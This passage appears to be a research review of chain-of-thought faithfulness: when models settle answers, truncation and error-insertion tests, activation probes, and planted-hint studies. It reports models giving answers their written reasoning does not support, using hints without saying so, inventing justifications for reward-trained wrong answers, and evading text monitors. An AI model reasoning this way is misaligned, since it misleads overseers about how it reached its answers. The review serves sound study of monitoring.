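Rahman and colleagues trained three small models on only eight mathematics problems. Llama-3.2-3B came within 1% of its maximum reward after 55 training steps, compared with 170 and 302 steps for two Qwen models. But by then its score on MATH-500, which tests other problems, had risen by only 10.8 points, compared with 32.1 and 29.7 for the Qwen models. Far fewer of Llama's correct responses had reasoning that supported them. Llama most likely memorized the eight answers and wrote derivations that had little to do with them. Its training reward hardly changed when Rahman and colleagues replaced up to 90% of the reference answers with common wrong ones, so it learned wrong answers just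 as readily. Claude Opus 4.6's tendency to answer 48 probably arose in a similar way.

The effect of outcome rewards depends on what the model learned beforehand. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama on 43,500 mathematics problems, using either finished solutions alone or solutions preceded by long reasoning traces that reach the right answer. They then trained both versions with outcome rewards. The version fine-tuned on the traces wrote supporting reasoning more often, took longer to reach its maximum reward and improved more on new problems. Additional pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text strengthened the effect but mostly failed without the traces. Outcome rewards can only reinforce outputs a model already produces, so a model that often writes sound derivations provides more of them to reinforce.

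The measurements of support are rough. They cover 16 responses to each of eight problems at each checkpoint, and a small human check found only fair agreement with the language-model judges. The models have at most 8 billion parameters. The link between support and learning was clearest in mathematics. On graph problems, Llama and Qwen had similar shares of supported answers, and on science problems the shares were high for every model, so support alone didn't distinguish the models that later did well.

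## When is the answer settled, before, during or after the written reasoning?

A model that ends a faulty derivation with 237 may have favored that number since reading the problem, reached it partway through, or picked it only when it had to give a final answer. The finished text could look the same in all three cases. Researchers use two kinds of experiment to tell them apart. In one, they change the text by cutting it short, inserting errors or rewording it, and check whether the answer changes. In the other, they read or alter the network's internal activity (its activations) as the model writes.

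To define when an answer is settled, *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) distinguishes answer onset from commitment. Answer onset is the first token at which a program reading the text could determine the answer. Commitment is the first position before answer onset at which the model clearly prefers its eventual answer and after which it never switches to another. The lead is the number of tokens between the two.

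Suppose a model is finding the perimeter of a triangle with sides 5, 12 and 13, and someone stops it after each of six sentences and makes it give an answer. If the forced answers are 17, 30, 17, 30, 30 and 30, the model commits at the fourth sentence, because its answer stays 30 from then on. If the written reasoning first states 30 in the sixth sentence, the model committed two sentences before it wrote the answer.

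### Cutting the reasoning short

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard text-based tests. They gave a model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 pieces of reasoning for each question. They then cut each piece short at different points, one sentence at a time, and asked the model to answer from what was left. If the answer is the same however early the cut comes, it was probably fixed before the model wrote the reasoning.

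The reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. The model scored 96% on the easiest science set with or without reasoning, so it had little left to work out. On AQuA, reasoning raised its accuracy from 28% to 43%.

Reasoning can also change answers without improving them. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a civil service exam, the model's answers were the second most sensitive to truncation, but reasoning raised its accuracy only from 42% to 43%. The written steps influenced many answers but moved them toward wrong options about as often as toward right ones.

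Larger models relied less on the written reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often after reasoning than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, larger models were also more likely to give the same answer with and without reasoning, and easier sums had the same effect.

The reasoning in those experiments averaged four sentences. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on three open reasoning models, which write much more. They forced an answer after every sentence and recorded how confident the model was in it. Confidence usually jumped instead of rising gradually. In solutions by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to MATH-500 problems, the largest rise from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues call that sentence the commitment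 boundary. On average, it came 13% to 23% of the way through Google's Gemma 4's reasoning, depending on the dataset, and 43% to 68% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's. After it, the models often kept hedging and rechecking, but the forced answer hardly changed.

To check this, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to AIME 2025 problems by up to 5 in either direction.

| Share of numbers altered | Same answer, numbers altered up to the boundary | Same answer, numbers altered after the boundary |
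| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is somewhat biased toward their conclusion. When they altered the later text, the model still had the intact earlier part, which was enough by itself to produce the answer, but when they altered the earlier text, they also removed everything after it. At the higher rate, altering the text after the boundary still changed more than a quarter of the answers, so the model doesn't ignore the later text.

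Many traces passed through one or more confident but temporary answers before the final answer settled. Separate attempts at the same MATH-500 problem tended to share these temporary answers, with a median overlap of 0.71, where 1 means identical sets. The problem itself therefore seems to make particular candidates likely. Similarly, the small Qwen model's candidates for the token game were often simple fractions of 2024.

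We can learn little from these results about answers recalled after a failed derivation, because Scalena and colleagues excluded nearly all such cases. They dropped every trace where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and kept only those where reasoning made the model much more confident in the correct answer.

Models can also commit to an answer much later. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) studies arithmetic and doesn't count an early correct answer if any later forced answer is wrong. By that standard, models committed to the answer near the end of the trace. They could often give the right answer straight from the prompt, but became less able to give it partway through the reasoning. A model that passes a direct-answer test may therefore still have to work out the answer again as it writes.

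### Inserting errors

In another of their tests, Lanham and colleagues replaced one sentence of the reasoning with a mistaken version and let the model continue. In one question, 30% of "Huhulians" own at least one TV, 24% of those own at least four, and the model has to find the percentage of all Huhulians who own at least four. The model had correctly multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 to get 7.2%. Given a sentence with 20% in place of 24%, it calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, and wrote that the correct answer was "therefore" 4.67%.

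That final answer, produced in an experiment, is unsupported. The model's result was 6%, and it chose 4.67% even though the correct option, 7.2%, was closer. Neither its derivation nor a rule of rounding to the nearest option explains the choice, although Lanham and colleagues give it as an example of the model choosing the option closest to its result.

If inserting an error into the written reasoning changes the answer, the model used the text. An answer that stays correct doesn't show whether the model used it, because the model may have answered from the question alone, or it may have read the steps and corrected the error, either in the text or silently, as in the spider example.

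von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested recovery on a large scale. They took correct traces from nine open reasoning models and interfered at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. They tried seven changes:

- a wrong reasoning step
- an invented mathematical fact
- the opening of reasoning about an unrelated topic
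- a random paragraph from Wikipedia
- random characters
- a correct step written by another model
- a paraphrase of everything written so far

Each model then continued its own altered trace eight times. Von Recum and colleagues mainly counted how often at least five of the eight continuations were right. Most models recovered nearly every time, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst.

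Many of the recoveries were visible in the text. In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number N gives a number 12 less than nine times N, so 500 + N = 9N − 12. After Von Recum and colleagues inserted a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9, the model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the relationship stated in the problem. Across models, expressions of doubt rose sharply after an alteration and returned to their usual rate, about 15% of sentences, within roughly five sentences. But this average doesn't show how many recoveries happened without a written correction.

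The choice of problems makes silent recovery more likely. All nine models had already solved every problem, so a model could do well by ignoring the damaged trace and solving the problem again. This explanation fits an experiment in which one model continued another's altered trace, where recovery depended almost entirely on which model was continuing. The 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered on 65% of problems when continuing its own traces and 67% when continuing those of QwQ-32B, a much stronger model. QwQ-32B recovered on 97% of problems when continuing the small model's traces.

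Some of the inserted errors may also have been harmless. For example, the supposedly wrong step that von Recum and colleagues print for the two-digit problem correctly gives the new number as both 500 more than the original and 12 less than nine times the original.

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) inserted several kinds of flaw into the reasoning of 13 models. Mathematical errors reduced the accuracy of small models by 50% to 60% but had much less effect on large ones. Large models may be better at correcting errors, or they may rely less on the written reasoning, and accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

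Paraphrasing the reasoning tests whether its wording affects the answer. Lanham and colleagues found that it made almost no difference to accuracy. Von Recum and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy more consistently than the other six changes they tested, although the drop was usually small. It also cut the share of sentences expressing doubt from about 15% to 7%, and the models continued in the same assured style, often finishing much sooner. The short explanations in the 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues probably contained little self-correction for a paraphrase to remove, which may explain the difference. In a reasoning model, a word such as "Wait" seems to make the model more likely to check its work, so wording that looks like filler can affect the answer.

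### Predicting the answer before any reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, tried to predict a model's final answer from its activations before it wrote any reasoning. They used five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence contains an anachronism. They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They then averaged the activations separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and subtracted the "no" average from the "yes" average. The difference gives a "yes" direction, and their probe scores a new question by how closely its activations point in that direction.

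The AUC, or area under the curve, measures the probe's accuracy. It is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" question. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means the scores separate the two groups perfectly. The probe's AUC was above 0.9 on most tasks.

A separate test used questions that each model had answered correctly. It replaced the model's reasoning with either an ellipsis or an edited version that implied the opposite answer. The ranges below cover the five models.

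| Task | AUC before reasoning | Answers changed by an ellipsis | Answers changed by opposite reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Whether an action is acceptable | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Whether a sports sentence is plausible | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probes were weakest on logical deduction, followed by the sports questions. Averaged over the five models, reasoning also improved accuracy the most on these two tasks, by 9 to 10 points. That makes sense if the models worked out many of those answers while writing.

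Cox and colleagues conclude from the replacement test that the models often decide before reasoning. The anachronism results point to a weaker conclusion, that the models leaned toward an answer in advance and wrote reasoning that agreed with it, but could still change the answer if the reasoning was altered. The probe predicted the models' answers on this task almost perfectly and removing the reasoning rarely changed them, but opposite reasoning changed most of them.

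A probe can also predict the answer without detecting a decision. If a sentence puts an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima, a network that represents the mismatch contains information that predicts the answer "yes". Cox and colleagues accept this reading and think the probes pick up general concepts such as "implausible", which determine the answer to a particular question, rather than a dedicated signal for the answer.

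To test whether the signal affects the answer, the researchers added a multiple of the probe's "yes" or "no" direction to the activations at every token the model wrote. This technique, called steering, flipped more than half of the answers. A random direction of the same size also flipped many, since a model too disrupted to reason will get about half of two-option questions wrong. But the probe's direction consistently flipped more, especially in the larger models.

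Steering produced some clear examples of unsupported answers. In one logic problem, a sports car is older than a jeep, which is older than a wagon. The steered model correctly deduced that the sports car is older than the wagon, then concluded that the sports car could be the newest. In another problem, it repeated that limes are the cheapest fruit, then rejected that same statement.

Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label the reasoning behind the flipped answers. To check its consistency, they drew a random sample of 200. The original labels for these were:

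| Premises | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All true | 5 | 40 |
| At least one false | 47 | 108 |

The conclusion didn't follow from the text in 148 of the 200 cases. In 108 of these the premises were also false, and many of those cases came from steering strong enough to make the writing incoherent. The 40 with true premises are more informative, because the reasoning stayed accurate and only the answer changed. An internal push toward an answer can therefore override a sound derivation. A strongly remembered value might have a similar effect, although these answers came from steering, not memory. In another 47 cases, the model invented a false premise that supported the answer, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backward from a suggested answer of 4 to a cosine of 0.8.

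These effects were weaker in gpt-oss-20b, the only reasoning model tested. The AUC was above 0.9 only for anachronisms, and steering flipped hardly any more answers than random directions did. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models depend more on what they write, since training rewards reasoning that leads to the right answer. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from one model and one steering method.

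### Following the answer through the trace

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied long reasoning traces by DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. At each point in a trace, they tried to predict which of four options the model would eventually choose. They used three methods: a probe that read the model's activations, a prompt that forced the model to answer at once, and a second language model, the monitor, that read only the text. If the probe finds the answer well before the monitor, the model has probably reached a conclusion that its text doesn't disclose. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

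On MMLU, which consists mostly of questions that test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor took much longer to reach the same accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved together.

The performativity rate compares how quickly the probe and the monitor gain accuracy over the trace. A rate near 0 means they improve at about the same speed. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, the two rates were closer, at 0.435 and 0.227, so some of its reasoning on the hard GPQA-Diamond questions also came after the answer was available internally.

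The monitor's instructions probably widened the gap. The monitor could answer "N/A" if the text so far didn't indicate a choice, which made it less likely to solve the question itself. Part of the gap therefore reflects cases where the model has a good first guess that the text doesn't yet state, which is not necessarily misleading.

Goodfire, where most of the team works, published a shorter account, *Reasoning Theater*, with an example of each pattern. On a history question, the probe assigned a high probability to the right answer before the prompt had ended, but the model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through every option. On a question about Python, the model favored option B until step 38, when it noted a detail of the language's syntax and switched to C. The probe's prediction changed along with the text.

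Difficulty depends on the model. For the smallest version of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, predictions of the final answer on MMLU started near chance and became accurate mainly in the second half of the reasoning. For the full model, with 671 billion parameters, the final answer was predictable almost immediately.

Expressions such as "Wait" and "Aha" were about twice as common in responses where the probe's confidence was low, which suggests that they reflect real uncertainty. But they didn't reliably appear when the probe's prediction changed. A backtrack in a failed derivation is therefore reasonable evidence that the model was unsure, but not that it changed its answer at that line.

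Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared when nine models reached the answer internally with when they wrote it, step by step, on seven sets of reasoning problems. After each step, they estimated the probability of the correct answer from the activations and counted the model as committed if that probability was above 30%. They also checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text yet. The two signals agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. In 58% of the mismatches, the internal signal barely changed while the model went on writing. Replacing the text of such steps left accuracy almost unchanged.

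Agreement varied from 4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning task to 92% for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on a harder variant of MMLU. Training for reasoning had no consistent effect. Compared with the original Qwen models, agreement was 6 percentage points higher in the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek version but 11 points lower in the 32-billion-parameter one.

The 61.9% needs careful interpretation because both signals track only the correct answer. If a model settles on a wrong answer at the first step and argues for a different answer until the last step, the correct answer may never appear in the activations or the text, and in that case the method would count every step as agreement. It can detect early commitment to a correct value such as 237, but not to a wrong guess.

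### Unfaithfulness and uncertainty

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* examines the answer step more closely. For each answer, a language model identifies the written steps that justify it. The method then compares how likely the tested model is to give various answers when it sees the question alone, the question with the justifying steps, and the question with the whole trace. D₂ measures how much the justifying steps change these probabilities, and D₁ how much the rest of the trace changes them further. The unfaithfulness of the answer is

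D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

For example, if D₂ is 1.9 and D₁ is 0.1, the unfaithfulness is 5%. Qwen3-30B, the largest model tested, averaged between 3% and 5.5% on three datasets, so most of the influence on its answers came from steps that justify them.

Answers tended to be more unfaithful when the model was less certain of them, as measured by the entropy of the answer's tokens. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possibilities. Across all models and datasets, the rank correlation between entropy and the answer's unfaithfulness ranged from 0.330 to 0.796, on a scale from −1 to 1. Unfaithfulness averaged over the whole trace showed no such pattern.

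For Qwen3-30B, wrong answers were slightly less unfaithful than right ones on two sets of mathematics problems and somewhat more unfaithful on a set of factual questions. When a model is uncertain, it seems to draw on whatever else is in its trace, such as an abandoned approach or a trial value, and this sometimes helps. Its answer would then resemble an educated guess, which would explain why an unsupported answer isn't necessarily wrong.

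Part of the correlation may be built into the method. When the justifying steps nearly determine the answer, uncertainty is low and the rest of the trace can change little. The method also assumes that at least one chain of written steps leads to the answer, which isn't true of a completely unsupported answer. And because every comparison includes the question, an answer that the model recalls directly from the question adds nothing to D₁. A confidently recalled 237 could appear both certain and faithful. The correlation is therefore better evidence about uncertain, weakly supported answers than about recalled ones.

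### When the derivation fails

No published experiment seems to have tracked when a model commits to an answer that it states after its written reasoning has visibly failed, but a few come close. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) studies wrong answers to multiple-choice questions about images. In 33.8% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors, the model already favored the wrong option by the midpoint of its reasoning and continued to favor it. In the other two thirds, it settled on its wrong answer in the second half. These errors aren't necessarily unsupported, though, because a wrong answer can follow from wrong steps.

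Subhnil, Belkhiter and Miehling (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, applied probes to incorrect traces from two small reasoning models to distinguish problems beyond a model's ability from traces ruined by a single bad step. For the larger model, a probe trained to predict whether the final answer would be right missed 81% of the traces ruined by one step and 47% of the traces where another attempt would have succeeded. A probe with a different training design, reading the same activations, missed a larger share of the second group than of the first. What a probe finds in a failing trace can therefore depend on how it was trained.

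The activations may also contain a value that the model doesn't use. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count identical items in a sequence. Models counted exactly up to some length, typically about 50 items, and then failed abruptly. Beyond that point, many of the wrong answers were round numbers that had little to do with the true count, and Dai and Fan describe these as guesses. In six open models, they could still read a rough signal of the count from the early layers, but the models didn't use it to answer. Changing the readable signal at the last token of the prompt had almost no effect on the number the model gave. Finding 237 in the activations with a probe therefore wouldn't prove that the model used that value when it wrote 237.

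The best individual evidence for an answer settled before the written reasoning remains Claude Opus 4.6's answer of 48, because a "say 48" feature was active while the model was reading the problem. In that case, however, the model had successfully derived the correct answer and gave 48 instead.

Someone with access to the model could learn more about the 237 case by stopping its trace after each line and forcing an answer many times. If 237 were common before the first line, the model could have reached it from the problem alone. If it became common only after the correct count of 27,904, the model probably used that count and reduced the fraction internally. If the answers switched to 60,671 after the mistaken subtraction and then returned to 237, that would suggest the model was following the text and then abandoned it. Widely scattered answers until the last line would suggest a late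 guess.

The test demands an answer, which, as Scalena and colleagues acknowledge, pushes the model to commit when it might have kept reasoning. This weakness matters most for failed derivations, because a stuck model will usually produce a number when it might otherwise have written that it was stuck.

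## What does an unsupported ending show about the rest of the written reasoning?

When a final answer doesn't follow from the written steps, as in the spider problem, the text is an incomplete record of how the model reached it. That doesn't mean the model wrote the earlier steps only for show. Barez and colleagues describe a model that miscalculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 and then, without comment, adds the correct length of 13 to the other two sides. The text doesn't explain the 13, but the written plan, to find the hypotenuse and add up the sides, may have determined what the model did next.

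### Three readings of one trace

In the divisor problem, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly counted 27,904 subsets, subtracted 1 by mistake, and wrote that 27,903 + 32,768 = 237. That text fits at least three accounts of what happened:

- Attempt, then jump: the steps record a real attempt at the problem. When it ended in an impossible value, the model substituted 237 and didn't report the switch.
- No part: the model would have answered 237 whatever it had written.
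- Narrowing: the text ruled out most answers but didn't pick one.

Narrowing is more plausible here than it may sound. The written fraction, 27,903/32,768, is about 0.852. The closest fractions with denominators of 32, 64 and 128 are 27/32, 55/64 and 109/128, which would give answers of 59, 119 and 237. A faint memory of the right answer might be enough to choose among those three, even if it was too weak to produce 237 on its own.

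Two experiments would help tell these accounts apart. In the first, a researcher could delete the derivation and ask for the answer many times. The second would remove the mistaken subtraction and change 27,904 to 28,160, which is exactly 55/64 of 32,768. The text would then lead to a believable answer of 119, apart from that false count.

| Account | After deleting the derivation | After the edit |
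| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempt, then jump | 237 may still be common | Mostly 119, because nothing has visibly failed |
| No part | 237 as often as before | Still 237 |
| Narrowing | 237 much less often | A mixture of 119, 237 and other values |

Deletion alone can't show whether the model jumped to 237 because the written reasoning failed or whether the text played no part, since the model could remember 237 in both cases. The edit helps distinguish them because it removes the failure that would have prompted the jump.

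Nobody seems to have published either experiment on this problem, and neither would be conclusive. Barez and colleagues point out that a network often has several routes to the same answer, so if an experimenter blocks one, another can take over. If the model still answered 237 after the deletion, it might nevertheless have used the text in the original run. A model may also behave abnormally when made to continue from text it would never have written.

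*Thought Branches* (2025) lets a model continue from successive points in its own trace and compares the answers it reaches, to find out whether an influence on the answer causes one highly illogical step or a slight bias that builds up mostly unstated. Unlike the forced answers described earlier, this method lets the model keep reasoning. In the divisor problem, if unsupported answers of 237 gradually became more common at later starting points, that would suggest the model narrowed in on 237 rather than jumped to it. The researcher would have to count only the unsupported answers, because 237 is correct and many continuations would reach it by sound reasoning.

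The results might not apply to final guesses that are wrong. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compares automatic measures of unfaithfulness with human labels and finds opposite patterns for right and wrong answers.

### Is the 237 trace unfaithful?

Anthropic calls the model's answer "unfaithful" because the model "expressed untrue information in its chain-of-thought". This tests whether the written steps are true, while faithfulness under the causal definition depends on whether they reflect the computation.

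The last line fails under both definitions, because 27,903 + 32,768 isn't 237 and adding those numbers isn't how the model got 237. The subtraction may fail under only one, because 27,903 is wrong but the model may really have subtracted 1 and carried on with the result. The next step is some evidence that it did, since the model wrote 27,903 as 3 × 9,301, which is correct for that number and wouldn't be for 27,904. The mistaken number therefore affected at least one later line, which counts against the idea that none of the derivation reflected the computation, but doesn't show that the number influenced 237.

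The two definitions can also disagree in the other direction, as when a model recites a memorized solution in which every line is true.

In the July 2025 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues called a trace faithful only if it was procedurally correct and accurately reflected the model's decision process. Under that definition, the wrong subtraction alone would have made the trace unfaithful. The November 2026 version no longer strictly requires correct steps.

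Anthropic doesn't use the word "faithful" consistently either. Its *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), a summary of a study by Chen, Benton and colleagues, defines a faithful trace as a true description of what the model was thinking, which is close to the causal definition. But elsewhere in the Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic reports "unfaithful or deceptive reasoning" on roughly 1% of the science and mathematics questions used in training. In a typical case, the model confidently settled on one answer in its reasoning and then gave a different one, which can happen without any false statement in the reasoning. Anthropic's best guess is that the model recognized the problem and gave the right answer even though its reasoning had led to a different one, which would be the attempt followed by a jump.

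### Visible and disguised gaps

Anthropic found those cases by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarize training transcripts and look for anything surprising. This method can catch a model whose reasoning visibly supports a different answer from the one it gives. It's much less likely to catch a model that builds a coherent argument for an answer it already had, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it worked backward from the user's suggested answer of 4 to get a cosine of 0.8. The 1% therefore mostly counts cases where the mismatch between reasoning and answer is visible in the text.

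A visible gap shows the reader where to stop trusting the text, but a disguised gap looks like a proof. Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction. They call a trace with a silently corrected error "partially useful", and a reader can find the inconsistency without access to the model. If the model took a hidden shortcut and wrote a coherent account around it, only an examination of the network's internals can reveal the shortcut. They consider a trace that gives a false reason for the answer the worst case and call it "actively misleading". Illogical shortcuts of the "after careful examination" kind fall somewhere in between, because a patient reader can still find the missing argument.

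### Planting the answer in the prompt

Nobody can be sure where the 237 came from. Researchers can avoid that problem by supplying the source themselves. They put a hint in the prompt, find the cases where it changes the model's answer, and check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, the correct option in the prompt's worked examples was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position on the real question too, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern.

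Chen and colleagues repeated the test with early reasoning models, using hints such as a Stanford professor's opinion or question metadata that contained the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used it, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The traces that omitted the hint were longer on average, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space. Anthropic also trained a model with outcome rewards on hard mathematics and coding problems to see if it would mention hints more often. The rate rose at first but leveled off at 28% on one test and 20% on another.

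In a further experiment, training rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to choose them more than 99% of the time, and in most test settings it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases. Some traces had a visible gap, where the model argued for the right option and then abruptly switched to the hinted one. In others, it invented reasons why the wrong option was right.

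In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) describe how training moved one model family from visible gaps in its reasoning toward disguised ones. They gave 100 multiple-choice questions with simple planted hints to four versions of OLMo-3, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate stages. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, the model followed hints most often but was also the most open about it. It often derived the right answer, noticed that the planted answer was different, and said it was going with the planted one. After the next stage, which used pairs of better and worse responses, it followed hints less often. When it did follow one, it tended to find a new derivation that ended at the planted answer and present the result as its own insight. A final stage of outcome rewards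 reduced hint-following again without making the model more open. The study covers one model family, and the descriptions come from reading transcripts, so other training methods may have different effects.

By 2025, Anthropic was reporting in its system cards that newer models hardly used such hints, which left too few cases to test. In July 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published a re-test of thirty models, ten of them Claude models, and found that those reports were mistaken, because all thirty still followed hints. They followed wrong hints less often than correct ones. The newest GPT-5.6 models were among the most likely to follow wrong hints, and they rarely mentioned the hints.

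All thirty models also acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median difference of 34 percentage points. Part of the difference could come from models that solved the question on a second try without using the hint. When Redwood Research removed the questions a model sometimes got right without help, the difference fell to 19 points but persisted for every model, possibly because correct answers are easier to justify. A model can often find a valid argument for a correct value, but it may have nothing except the hint to cite for a wrong one. If the same is true of remembered answers, correct ones will usually appear in traces with no visible gap in the reasoning, and 237 is an exception.

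Redwood Research couldn't reproduce Chen and colleagues' figures for DeepSeek-R1, which followed wrong hints far less often in Redwood's tests. The measured rate at which R1 mentioned the hints also depended on which model graded the traces. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the grader, the rate was far above the published 39%, while the older Claude 3 Opus gave a rate close to 39%. The percentages are therefore much less certain than the basic finding that models sometimes use hints without mentioning them.

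### Does leaving something out make a trace unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues conclude from this research that nobody should treat a trace as an explanation without an independent check, such as changing the steps in an experiment or examining the network's internals. In the main reply, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false, because no short text can list everything that influenced a network.

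To show this, they took traces that the hint test had labeled unfaithful and replaced each one with three dots. In many settings, this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one it changed 60%. In those cases, the trace had contributed to the answer even though it left out the hint. Where the answer stayed the same, the trace may have had no effect on it.

Zaman and Srivastava also separated the hint's direct influence from the influence it had by changing the written reasoning. Let p be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. Then

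direct effect = p(hinted question, original reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(original question, reasoning written under the hint) − p(original question, original reasoning)

Suppose p, the probability of the hinted answer, is 0.10 for the original question with its original reasoning. If adding the hint to the question raises p to 0.30, the direct effect is 0.20. Now suppose the experimenter instead leaves the question unchanged and swaps in the reasoning the model wrote when given the hint. If p rises to 0.35, the indirect effect is 0.25, and the swapped reasoning has moved the model toward the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

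With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions. In several cases, the reasoning lowered the probability of the other options more than the hint did directly. This is good evidence that narrowing happens, at least in models of 3 to 8 billion parameters answering multiple-choice questions.

Another of their arguments is weaker. When they sampled 16 responses per question, Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor at least once on close to 90% of questions. They take this as a sign that the traces that didn't mention the professor were merely incomplete. But a model that mentioned the professor only 13% of the time on every question would reach about 89% over 16 attempts, and a person who read just one of its traces would usually see no mention.

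Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness but say that any notable amount is still a dangerous risk. Much of the disagreement is about what readers want to learn from the trace. The possible overstatement is some reassurance to readers who want to know whether the written steps mattered, but those who want to know why the model gave its answer still haven't learned about the hint.

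### When the model needs the text

Written reasoning is more informative when the model can't reach the answer without it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave models math problems they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to each answer. Some clues were too complicated for the models to use without written reasoning. In 21,272 responses involving those clues, METR found only three in which the model plausibly showed neither its work on the clue nor that it was using one. METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

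METR's standard is looser than the one Chen and colleagues used. Suppose the clue is that the answer equals 7 + 8 × 2. A model passes METR's standard if it writes out the steps, even if it claims to have seen in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2. It fails if it skips the steps and attributes the answer, 23, to "divine inspiration". The last line of the 237 trace is closer to the second case.

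Dhoot and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated the 2025 Gemini experiment by Emmons and colleagues on eleven newer models. All eleven followed simple hints more often than chance would explain, often with no mention of this in their output. For most of them, unmentioned use of complicated hints fell to nearly the level expected by chance. The main exception was Qwen3.5-122B, though its complicated hints were of a different type. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complicated hints often, but its output almost always mentioned this.

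What counts as complicated depends on the model. Written reasoning greatly improved most models' ability to multiply long numbers, but it hardly helped Opus 4.8, which could already do much of this multiplication internally.

This reassurance doesn't apply to 237. Recalling a number takes no written reasoning, and Opus 4.5 could plausibly have computed this one internally. When a failed derivation ends in a correct answer, the ending deserves more suspicion if the model could have recalled the answer or computed it internally. If it could have done neither, the text probably contains at least some of the work.

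Some researchers think the meaning of the text hardly matters. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati compares a trace to mumbling that jogs the memory. On this view, the words help the model retrieve an answer but needn't describe how it does so. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees. He says the company's models reason as a human would, and he dismisses some of the critical research as based on obsolete models. For the divisor problem, Kambhampati's view leads to a different prediction from all three accounts above. Deleting the derivation should make 237 less common, but editing it to lead to 119 should make little difference.

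### How much control models have over their traces

Disguised gaps would be more worrying if models could control how they write their traces, but at present they mostly can't. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026) tested 13 reasoning models on problems with an added instruction about the chain of thought, such as to write only in lowercase letters. The models' compliance rates ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. They often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction and kept breaking it, much as Claude Opus 4.6 kept writing 48. The full paper, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied 5% of the time with instructions such as to reason about a genetics problem without the word "chromosome".

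Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell when models reasoned for longer or had more training with rewards. For one small OLMo-3 model, control fell by more than a factor of ten during that training. Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised control slightly.

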